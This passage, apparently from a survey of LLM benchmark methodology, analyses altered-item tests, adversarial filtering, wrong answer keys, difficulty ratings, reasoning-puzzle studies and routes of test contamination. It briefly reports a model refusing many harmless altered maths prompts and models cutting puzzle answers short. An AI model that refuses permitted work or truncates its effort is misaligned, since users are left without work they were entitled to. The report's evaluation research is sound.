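| Right in both forms | Right only in original | Right only in altered | Wrong in both | Fall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 18 | 0 | 50 | 9 points | 5 to 13 |
| 120 | 30 | 12 | 38 | 9 points | 3 to 15 |
| 90 | 60 | 42 | 8 | 9 points | −1 to 19 |

Language models often answer the same question differently the second time, so some results would change even if the questions were not altered. An experimenter can measure this variation by running the original questions again. If about 12 results change in each direction, random variation can account for the 12 questions that the model got right only in the altered form, and for about 12 of the 30 that it got right only in the original form. That would leave about 18 to explain.

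### New numbers and irrelevant clauses in arithmetic

GSM8K is a collection of primary-school arithmetic word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates in which a program can replace the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each template, making 50 test sets of 100 questions. The same method could produce a new test for every evaluation.

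Scores varied from set to set, and the average fell when the numbers changed. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such results as evidence that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

The variation in scores between sets is weak evidence that a model is sensitive to the numbers in the questions. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, whatever the numbers. Its score on a set of 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The expected gap is somewhat smaller if the model always solves some questions and never solves others, but a gap of 15 points can still occur without any sensitivity to the numbers.

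For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions lay in the upper part of the range of scores on altered sets. This is weaker evidence of a decline than 21 independent results would be, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than their altered versions, most models would score lower on the altered versions for the same reason. The 5,000 generated questions also provide less information than 5,000 separate problems would, because they come from only 100 templates.

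New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, since 17 × 23 is more difficult than 10 × 20. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a model fails after such a change, it is unclear whether the reasoning or the calculation went wrong.

In one test, *GSM-Symbolic* added to each problem a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% on problems with such clauses, which is too much to attribute to chance.

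Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, examined whether it matters that the added text contains a number. They started with problems such as one about Josh, who buys a house, repairs it and wants to know his profit. In one version they inserted "He keeps running to exercise", and in another "He runs 60 meters each sprint". Sentences without numbers had little effect on most models when the experimenters added only one. Sentences with numbers did more damage, as these accuracies on GSM8K show:

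| Model | Original | One added sentence | Twice as many added sentences as original ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.41% | 95.74% | 93.93% |
| GPT-4o | 96.28% | 94.31% | 92.16% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.09% | 84.46% | 67.32% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.53% | 47.46% | 11.98% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored nearly as well as GPT-4o on the original problems, but adding one sentence lowered its score by almost five times as many points as GPT-4o's. The original test did not reveal this large difference between the two models.

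Even o3's small drop in accuracy is probably real. If the test contained all 1,319 problems in the standard GSM8K test set, o3 got about 34 wrong before the change and 56 after it, so the results of at most 90 problems can have changed. With 90 changes, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 19 in either direction, and the actual difference is about 22. This calculation works without the results for each problem only because o3 made so few mistakes.

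The same is not true of the experiment's results on AIME, a much harder American school competition. The 2025 edition has 30 problems, and o3's score fell from 88.67% to 87.33% with one added sentence. If the scores average five attempts at each problem, the drop is two answers in 150.

Some of the larger falls are also open to doubt. Sun and colleagues wrote the added sentences without numbers with help from GPT-4 and then inspected them, but they took the sentences with numbers from other GSM8K problems. A borrowed sentence can accidentally be relevant to its new problem. For instance, "She gave 4 of them to her brother" changes the answer if it is added to a problem about another girl's apples. The versions with many added sentences are also much longer, so they combine the effects of irrelevant numbers and length.

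In another experiment, Sun and colleagues deleted the final question from each problem. Models still gave the original answer in 20% to 40% of cases, which they interpret as a sign of memory or pattern matching. But anyone who reads about a man who buys a house, repairs it and sees its value rise can guess that the question will be about his profit. The result would be more convincing if it came only from stories that could lead to several questions.

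### Changes that defeat the original method

If a problem's numbers change but the method for solving it doesn't, a model can succeed by repeating a procedure it remembers. *MATH-Perturb*, by Huang and colleagues (2025), checks for this with two altered versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The original method still works on the simple version, but a small change to the text makes it fail on the hard version.

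Suppose we want the smallest value of x + 9/x when x is greater than 0. The two terms always multiply to 9, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so x = 3 and the answer is 6. If we replace 9 with 16, the same method gives 8. But if we keep the 9 and require x to be at least 4, the method fails because x can't be 3. The sum increases as x moves beyond 3, so the smallest allowed value is 4 + 9/4 = 6.25, at x = 4. A model that applies the familiar method without checking the new condition will answer 6.

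On the hard version, accuracy fell by 16.49% for o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, and by 12.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Huang and colleagues suggest that models sometimes apply a learned method without checking whether it still applies.

The hard versions are more difficult than the originals, so the fall alone does not establish this. Even a student who had never seen the original problem would probably find x + 9/x harder with the additional condition. The wrong answers are more informative. A model that often gives the answer the old method would produce, such as 6 in the example, is probably reusing that method. If its errors are scattered, the added difficulty is a better explanation for the fall.

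### The same problem in disguise

Golikov and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty by leaving the mathematics unchanged. They altered the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME in 13 ways. These included inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives, replacing words with their opposites, reversing the order of words or letters, arranging the characters in a zigzag on a grid, and mixing two problems together word by word.

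Every prompt explained how to recover the original text, which the model had to do before solving the problem. The experimenters also checked that a computer program could undo each change exactly. This strongly protects against wrong answer keys, because the recovered problem is identical to the original and so has the same answer.

The tests covered eight models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were largely unaffected, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts. The five models with openly available parameters did much worse. They lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average across the 13 alterations, and some lost all of it on particular alterations.

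These numbers combine several kinds of failure. A refusal shows that a model is unreliable with strange text, but not that it cannot solve the problem. A model that decodes the text incorrectly may then reason correctly about the wrong problem. The experimenters also limited outputs to 32,000 tokens and counted any output that reached the limit as a failure, so a model could lose points by using too many tokens on decoding.

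A second experiment suggests that decoding a scrambled problem may also disrupt the reasoning that follows. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the answer to the last. Accuracy on that problem fell for the open models they tested, which had 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. It seems that what a model has already written can harm its later reasoning, so a poor score on a scrambled problem may partly reflect the long decoding that comes first.

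An experimenter could find where the model fails by scoring the two stages separately. They could ask the model only to recover the text, then test it on the original problem after a decoding task of the same length.

### Altered coding tasks

DeepSWE tests coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, on 113 software engineering tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that the tasks are written from scratch, which limits contamination. Hand-written checks test how the finished program behaves.

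In MaxxBench, Lo and Lo (2026) altered 89 of these tasks by changing the requirements or the starting code. An altered task might, for instance, require lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and the checks to match. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, then repeated the comparison with two recent models on their own computers:

| Model | 89 original tasks | 89 altered tasks | Fall |
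|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Models attempted each original task four times and each altered task twice, and the scores are the share of attempts that passed the checks. Qin and colleagues conclude that leading models may be overfitted to particular benchmarks, meaning that they have improved on familiar tasks more than in general ability.

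The study gives no confidence intervals, but they can be roughly estimated from the totals. If all attempts are independent, the margin of error is about ±8 points for both falls, so neither is likely to be due to chance. If the attempts at any one task always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 89 observations in each form. The margins are then about ±13 points for DeepSeek and ±12 for Kimi, which puts DeepSeek's fall close to the limit of what chance could produce. A task-by-task comparison would probably settle the matter and would also show whether a few altered tasks account for most of the fall.

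Even if both falls are real, overfitting is only one possible cause. An added requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. Some requirements may also go against common practice, so an agent with normal programming habits would fail them even if it had never seen DeepSWE. That would still be a practical weakness, because users often have unusual requirements, but it would not mean the original score was inflated. Both models took the same altered tasks, so their similar losses do not help to decide between these explanations.

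### A case where new numbers made little difference

Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoLaux*, report a different result for geometry. Their benchmark uses problems with diagrams from Chinese secondary-school entrance examinations. They chose 159 calculation problems with fairly short solutions, reasoning that models do well on these and that any reliance on memory would be easier to see. They used Gemini 3 Pro to replace the numbers, and people checked that the geometry and the question had stayed the same.

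Fu and colleagues tested five models and found no significant change. These are the shares of correct final answers for four of them:

| Model | Solutions of 1–4 steps, before and after | Solutions of 5–8 steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 89.7% → 85.4% | 82.3% → 79.8% |
| o3 | 94.5% → 95.2% | 94.7% → 94.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% → 97.6% | 95.4% → 94.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95.2% → 95.2% | 84.5% → 86.8% |

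When the experimenters translated a larger set of 330 problems from Chinese into English, the five models' overall scores changed by similar amounts, between −3.6 and +3.9 points. Translation should not affect the correct answers, so this gives a rough idea of how much scores vary when the mathematics stays the same.

The experiment is too small to rule out a modest effect, and the study reports no statistical test. If 20 of the 159 results changed for a model, ten in each direction, the 95% interval for the change in its score would extend about 5.5 points to either side of zero. Claude's score fell in both groups, and a real loss of 3 or 4 points would fit the data as well as no loss would.

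The alterations may also have been fairly minor. In the published example, a circle's diameter is divided into segments of 5 and 1, which the altered version changes to 10 and 2. This doubles every length in the figure, and the answer doubles too, from 3 + √2 to 6 + 2√2. The altered problem should be no harder for a model that can solve the original.

The *GeoLaux* results are compatible with those of the studies that found large falls. *GeoLaux* changed only the numbers, used problems that most of its models could already solve, and had people check the altered versions. The largest falls in arithmetic came from irrelevant information and mostly affected smaller or older models. Fu and colleagues conclude that their dataset is free from data leakage, but a model could have learned the method from the original problems and applied it to the new numbers, so equal scores do not prove that the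 original problems were absent from the training data.

### Other reasons why scores fall

A lower score on altered items is evidence of shallow understanding only if other explanations are less plausible. The altered items may be harder, their answer keys may be wrong, their text may be unnatural, or the difference may be due to chance.

An experimenter can check whether the altered items are harder by giving both versions to people who have seen neither. In Adversarial SQuAD, people scored lower on the altered passages, but their scores fell much less than the models' did, so greater difficulty explains part of the models' drop.

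Researchers can also compare a recent model with one that finished training before the benchmark appeared. Suppose that altering the items lowers the recent model's score from 84% to 68% and the older model's from 60% to 45%. The losses are nearly equal, and the older model cannot have seen the test, so the altered items are probably just harder. If the older model had fallen only from 60% to 58%, familiarity with the original test would better explain the recent model's loss. Researchers use a similar comparison to look for contamination when they test models on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K.

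Wrong answer keys lower the score of even a perfect model. If 5% of the altered items have a wrong key, a model that solves 90% of them correctly will score about 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and appear to lose 4.5 points. To estimate the error rate, people can solve a random sample of the altered items without seeing the key. Checking only the items that models fail would miss cases where a model gets credit because its wrong answer matches a wrong key.

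Unnatural text is harder to rule out as a cause of lower scores, because there is no clear boundary between a distraction and a misleading question. Readers normally assume that a writer mentions something for a reason, and school problems usually mention that some kiwis are small only if it matters. A model that subtracts the small kiwis may have learned this reasonable assumption. The experimenter could state in the problem that some details may be irrelevant and see how much of the fall in scores remains.

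Sun and colleagues found that most models ignored irrelevant sentences without numbers, such as one about Josh's exercise habits in a story about house repairs, but many were misled by sentences with numbers, such as one about the length of his sprints. The two examples are equally out of place in the story, so strangeness alone cannot explain the difference. However, the two groups of sentences came from different sources, so a stricter test would use the same sentence with and without its number.

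Chance is the easiest of these explanations to check if the experimenters publish the result for every item and run both the original and altered versions more than once. But even a very narrow confidence interval shows only that the drop in score is real, and harder items or wrong answer keys would also cause a real drop.

A model's wrong answers can distinguish between causes that produce the same score. A model that remembers the original answer should sometimes give it to the altered question. Fu and colleagues found that, on their 159 geometry problems, GPT-4.1 did this 2.5% of the time, o3 and Claude 4.5 Thinking did it 1.3% of the time, and the other two models never did. So at most about four of each model's answers could have come from remembering the original solution, and some of those may have been ordinary mistakes.

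## What do test sets made of hard examples measure?

Benchmark designers look for hard items because a test cannot distinguish between good models if they all get nearly everything right. But they use "hard" in at least three senses: a chosen model gets the item wrong, people or a statistical analysis rate it as difficult, or a program generated it with more parts or steps. These criteria often select different items, and a low score can have a different cause under each.

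### Filtering out what a model finds easy

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives the beginning of a caption, such as one about a woman who sits down at a piano, and four possible endings, one of them real. People who write wrong endings tend to leave clues in the length or word choice, so the researchers had a language model write 1,023 endings for each caption and looked for the ones hardest to tell from the real ending.

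They called this selection adversarial filtering. In each round, they split the questions at random, trained a classifier on one part to distinguish real endings from generated ones, and applied it to the other part. If the classifier rated a generated ending below the real one, that ending was too easy, and they replaced up to two such endings per question with ones it rated higher. The classifier combined four simple models that used only stylistic features, and its accuracy fell over the rounds from about 60% to nearly chance. Finally, paid online workers removed generated endings that were gibberish or better than the real one.

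People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models scored below 60%. BERT scored above 86% before the end of the year.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT had scored 86.7% on SWAG. They trained and tested it on altered versions of the dataset. Its score fell only to 74.8% when they removed the beginning of each caption, leaving only the four endings. When they also scrambled the words in each ending, BERT still scored 60.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. Scrambled endings without a beginning contain very little information about what happens next, so BERT must have relied largely on differences between human and machine text that the simpler filter had missed.

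For HellaSwag, the researchers repeated the filtering with BERT-Large as the classifier, took some of the material from WikiHow articles, and replaced the old text generator with GPT, a better one. After filtering, BERT-Large still found the real ending about 75% of the time when the old generator wrote the false endings, but less than 30% of the time when GPT wrote them. On the 70,000 finished questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%.

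Sakaguchi and colleagues (2020) removed whole questions instead of replacing wrong answers when they built WinoGrande. Each of its questions is a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it, as in "The jar did not fit in the box because the ___ was too small". Their algorithm is called AFLite, and Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) set out its steps in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. A language model that has trained on separate examples of the task turns each question into a list of numbers. The algorithm then splits the questions at random many times. For each split, it trains a simple classifier on the lists in one part and predicts the answers in the other. Every question i gets a predictability score:

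p̃(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i

If 20 classifiers predicted the answer to a question and 18 of them were right, the question's score is 0.9. AFLite removes the questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores exceed a threshold, and repeats the process on the rest until few questions exceed the threshold or the set has shrunk to a chosen size.

AFLite removes questions whose answers a simple classifier can predict from the lists of numbers produced by a capable language model. The rationale is that such a simple classifier can only exploit superficial patterns, but some questions may be predictable because the language model has learned the skill that the test is supposed to measure, and AFLite removes those too.

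### Questions that models have already failed

People can also write new questions meant to make a particular model fail. For ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, workers saw at once whether the model got each of their examples wrong, and they had an incentive to write ones it did get wrong. The model was BERT-Large in the first of three rounds and RoBERTa-Large in the other two, where it had been trained on the examples from earlier rounds. Dynabench (Kiela and colleagues, 2021) is a platform for continuing this process with newer models.

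Phang and colleagues trained 18 models on ordinary examples of the task, then tested them on ANLI. About half did no better than guessing on the first round's examples. On the later rounds, only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, clearly beat guessing.

BIG-Bench Hard selects whole tasks. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) chose the 23 tasks in BIG-bench on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. When they prompted the model Codex to write out its reasoning before answering, it beat the average rater on 17 of them, so the tasks had been hard partly because of how researchers had prompted the models. By 2024, leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and in 2025 Kazemi and colleagues replaced every task with a harder one to make BIG-Bench Extra Hard. When the new set was released, the best reasoning model scored 44.8% on it.

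*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of specialist questions from many academic subjects, sent submitted questions to human review only if several leading models had failed to answer them. The best models scored below 10% when it was released in January 2025. In November, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Such gaps have usually closed within a few years, and recently within months. Low scores when a test is released are poor evidence of a lasting limit, because the designers chose the items to produce low scores.

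### Is the test fair to the model that did the filtering?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that adversarial filtering can change what a test measures. If the filter model handles negation well, filtering removes most questions about negation, although negation is still part of the task. Another model could then outscore the filter model just by making different mistakes, without being better at the task as a whole.

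Phang and colleagues tested this by applying AFLite to the evaluation questions of four datasets, using each of their 18 models in turn as the filter. Filtering with a stronger model usually made the questions harder for all models. On MNLI, which has the same task as ANLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest model filtered the questions, no model scored above 45%, while guessing would score about 33%.

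Filtering made the questions harder for the model used as the filter than for the others. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the filter, and none rose. The same pattern appeared in ANLI, where RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the rounds in which it had been the opponent. This happened even though Phang and colleagues had trained their own copy of it, so the two copies must have shared many errors.

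The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues point out that this is partly to be expected, because as the questions get harder, more models are close to guessing and small differences decide the order. If 500 questions remained, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Chance alone could then reorder many of the 18 models if their scores were all between 35% and 45%.

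HellaSwag weakens the objection that filtering is unfair to the model that does it, because BERT-Large did the filtering and still got the highest score of all the models tested. But BERT-Large was the strongest model to begin with, so filtering could have lowered its score more than the other models' scores and still left it ahead. Ruling this out would require knowing its lead on the same questions before filtering. HellaSwag also filtered wrong endings and had people check the results, which probably damages a task less than removing entire questions.

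They also argued that a benchmark should be updated with a new round of filtering whenever a stronger model appears. This would keep the test difficult, but scores from different rounds would no longer be comparable. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several models, so that the test doesn't put only one of them at a disadvantage, and advise against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it.

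### Failures that were only bad luck

A set of questions that a model failed can look harder than it is, even if the selection doesn't favor one model over another. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, independently on each attempt. In one run, it fails about 300. If we collect these into a "hard" set, its score on them from that run is 0%, because we chose only questions it failed. If we run it again on the set, it gets about 210 right, or 70%, because the set is no harder for it than the original test.

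Real questions differ in difficulty, so the effect is usually weaker. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model solves question i. The expected score of a second run on the questions that failed in the first is:

expected score = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

Suppose the model solves 500 questions 95% of the time and the other 500 45% of the time. Its average is still 70%. On its first run, the model fails about 25 of the easier questions and 275 of the harder ones, and on a second run it gets about 49% of those 300 right. The selected questions are harder than average, but most of the apparent drop from 70% to 0% was chance. A new model of the same ability would also score about 49%, which a careless reader could mistake for progress.

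Running the model several times before selecting questions removes most of the noise. If a question enters the hard set only after five failures, about 25 of the harder questions and practically none of the easier ones remain in this example. The model still solves 45% of those 25 on the next attempt, because it has a 45% chance of solving any of the harder questions.

This kind of noise cannot explain RoBERTa-Large's result on ANLI. If its original failures had been random, the second copy would have had an ordinary score, but it scored below chance.

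### Wrong answer keys collect among the failures

A question with a wrong answer key can look hard because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. Suppose that 50 of a test's 1,000 questions have wrong keys and that a model correctly answers 90% of the other 950. It is marked wrong on the 95 it misses and, assuming its answers never match the wrong keys, on all 50 questions with wrong keys. If those 145 questions become the hard set, about 34% of its keys are wrong, compared with 5% in the full test.

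If e is the share of wrong keys in the full test and a is the model's accuracy on the other questions, the share among its failures is:

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The problem gets worse as the model gets better, because real failures become rarer while the wrong keys stay:

| Accuracy on questions with correct keys | Real failures | Wrong keys | Wrong keys as a share of the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
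| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 70% | 285 | 50 | 15% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

Phang and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in real data. For two of their datasets, five people had labelled every evaluation question. The stronger the filter model, the less these people agreed about the questions that survived. They agreed closely about those that AFLite removed in its first round. Low agreement does not prove that a label is wrong, because a question may be ambiguous, or difficult enough for careless people to miss. Phang and colleagues suggest that such questions could still be useful if researchers collected more human answers and asked models to predict how people's answers divide, which is information that a single correct label leaves out.

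The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model sees a description of a problem and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Three software engineers checked every task before the set appeared in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

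In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that a correct program did not need. One task called for a tool to read type hints, but its tests also required a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed. In 26 other tasks, the tests checked for things that the description did not call for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

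With 64 attempts, it is unlikely that many of the 138 tasks were included by bad luck. OpenAI audited only these tasks, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share of flawed tasks would be 16.4%. A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room for improvement without solving flawed tasks, whatever a model's real ability. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning mentioned release notes that described the detail missing from the task description. A model that has already seen the solution has an advantage when the tests require something that the description leaves out.

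OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. A later audit found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to the AI news site NeuronFeed.

*Humanity's Last Exam* accepted only questions that models got wrong. This made wrong answer keys likely, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the key is wrong. Reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. After release, the organisers paid people to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full. FutureHouse, an AI-for-science research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked each question's problem statement, answer and explanation separately. Among the questions that did not pass its first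 check, the answers and especially the explanations were invalid or uncertain much more often than the problem statements.

FrontierMath's problems come from professional mathematicians, yet Epoch AI's corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. When the most difficult tier appeared in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 corrected problems in September 2026. These scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can explain only part of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible, a perfect model would still have scored 58%.

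### Training on easy items and testing on hard ones

A difficulty rating that does not depend on one model's failures avoids some of these problems. Researchers can also use it to train a model on easy items and test it on hard ones, much like a length split, where they train on short items and test on long ones.

Experiments comparing easy and hard training data have given conflicting results. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, found that this happened more reliably for models that grade solutions than for models that produce them. Pikus and colleagues (2025) got the best results by training only on the hardest examples.

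Part of the disagreement may come from how each study rated difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used item response theory, a method that examination boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty β with probability:

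P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 12% when it is two units lower. Kordi and colleagues fitted this formula to existing results from more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. With so many models, one unlucky run hardly affects an item's difficulty rating. The ratings also held for newer models whose results were not used in the fit. Their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest items to the hardest.

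The difficulty ratings were only weakly related to what people consider difficult. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the items in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The number of reasoning steps in the solution had a correlation of 0.49 with the rating on GSM8K, but −0.08 on MATH. School grade and experts' judgements were also weakly related to the ratings for most of the datasets.

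Kordi and colleagues then sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training usually helped less as the difference in difficulty between the training and test groups grew, and when the difference was large, the model sometimes did worse than before training. On BBH, the dataset made from BIG-Bench Hard, training on the hardest items lowered scores on the easy ones.

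This evidence is much stronger for some benchmarks than for others. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so each group contains about 1,200. GSM8K has 1,319, so each group used for training or testing contains about 132. A score of 50% on 132 questions has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, and 132 examples may be too few to teach a model much.

Wrong answer keys could also contribute to the poor results of training on hard items. Nearly all of the thousands of models will appear to fail a question with a wrong key, so the formula will rate it as very difficult. The hardest group may therefore contain many wrong answers, and a model trained on them would learn mistakes. Checking the keys in the hardest group and repeating the training would show how much this matters.

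Kordi and colleagues conclude that good results on tests made only of hard problems, such as *Humanity's Last Exam* or the AIME, do not guarantee good results on easier ones. This caution is sensible, though their experiment supports it only indirectly. They found that a little additional training on hard problems does not reliably improve performance on easy ones, but a model that does well on the AIME has normally trained on many easy problems too.

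### Puzzles that a program makes harder

With generated puzzles, the experimenter can raise the difficulty step by step, and a program can check every move, so wrong answer keys are much less of a concern. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four such puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles were swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

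The main comparison tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models with and without long reasoning, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, but long reasoning helped on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of all the models fell to almost 0%. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

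Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus, replied that the experiment had partly measured how much text the models were able or willing to write. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the list of moves grows quickly:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
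| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, so the puzzle with 13 disks was impossible under these rules. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. But accuracy had already collapsed at around eight disks, which Lawsen accepts is far below the limit. He attributes this to models cutting their answers short, and cites one that stopped with the remark that this was to avoid making the answer too long. When he instead asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded. However, he ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memory.

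The models seem to have made more errors per move in larger puzzles, even near the beginning. A constant error rate would also make models fail more often on longer solutions, as in the earlier example of the cups, but the positions of the errors are evidence against it. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40, which suggests an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would finish the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it.

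Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of output length directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. The exact point is uncertain because they made only ten attempts per size, but long answers cannot be the only cause of the failures.

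Lawsen's other objection was more damaging. Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat for three people in all the larger River Crossing puzzles. With that boat, puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, so the models had lost points for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from the revised version of their paper and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution of 11 moves exists.

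When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest puzzles for it had four or five pairs and a boat for three. This is probably because a boat for four allows a very simple method, in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back until everyone is across. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but no actor ever leaves their own agent. A boat for three cannot hold two complete pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and check the rule at every step.

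Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the original failures on River Crossing to unsolvable puzzles, but the puzzle with three pairs can be solved, and the original models failed on it too. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the puzzles that used a two-person boat, so the results with three pairs probably differ because the models differ.

The number of pairs and the number of possible positions are both poor measures of this puzzle's difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of positions for n pairs, including those that break the rule, as 2²ⁿ⁺¹, and reports that performance drops rapidly as complexity grows. By this count, five pairs have 2,048 positions and 100 pairs have 2²⁰¹, yet the 100-pair puzzle was easier for Gemini because the boat was larger.

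## How does test data get into training data, and how much is there?

Contamination can happen without anyone trying to cheat, because researchers publish most benchmarks on the public web, where developers also collect much of their training text. A test item can enter a training corpus as an exact copy, in an altered form, or as a different problem with the same solution. Exact copies are fairly easy to count if the corpus is open. The other forms are much harder to find, and recent work suggests they can be far more common.

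### Routes into the corpus

Test data enters training data most directly when the training set includes a copy of the benchmark file. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists other routes: blogs, teaching materials, solution write-ups, instruction datasets with similar questions, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher score.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced individual test items to web pages that contain them. Some benchmarks took their items from the web. The AIME problems, for example, appear on the mathematics site Art of Problem Solving. Other datasets reuse benchmark items. One contains GSM8K problems with deliberate mistakes in the solutions, to test whether models notice them, so a model that uses this dataset is trained on the right question with a wrong answer. Blogs and papers also quote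 items as examples. One blog post quotes a question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some matches seem to be coincidences, such as a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, that also appears on a quiz site.

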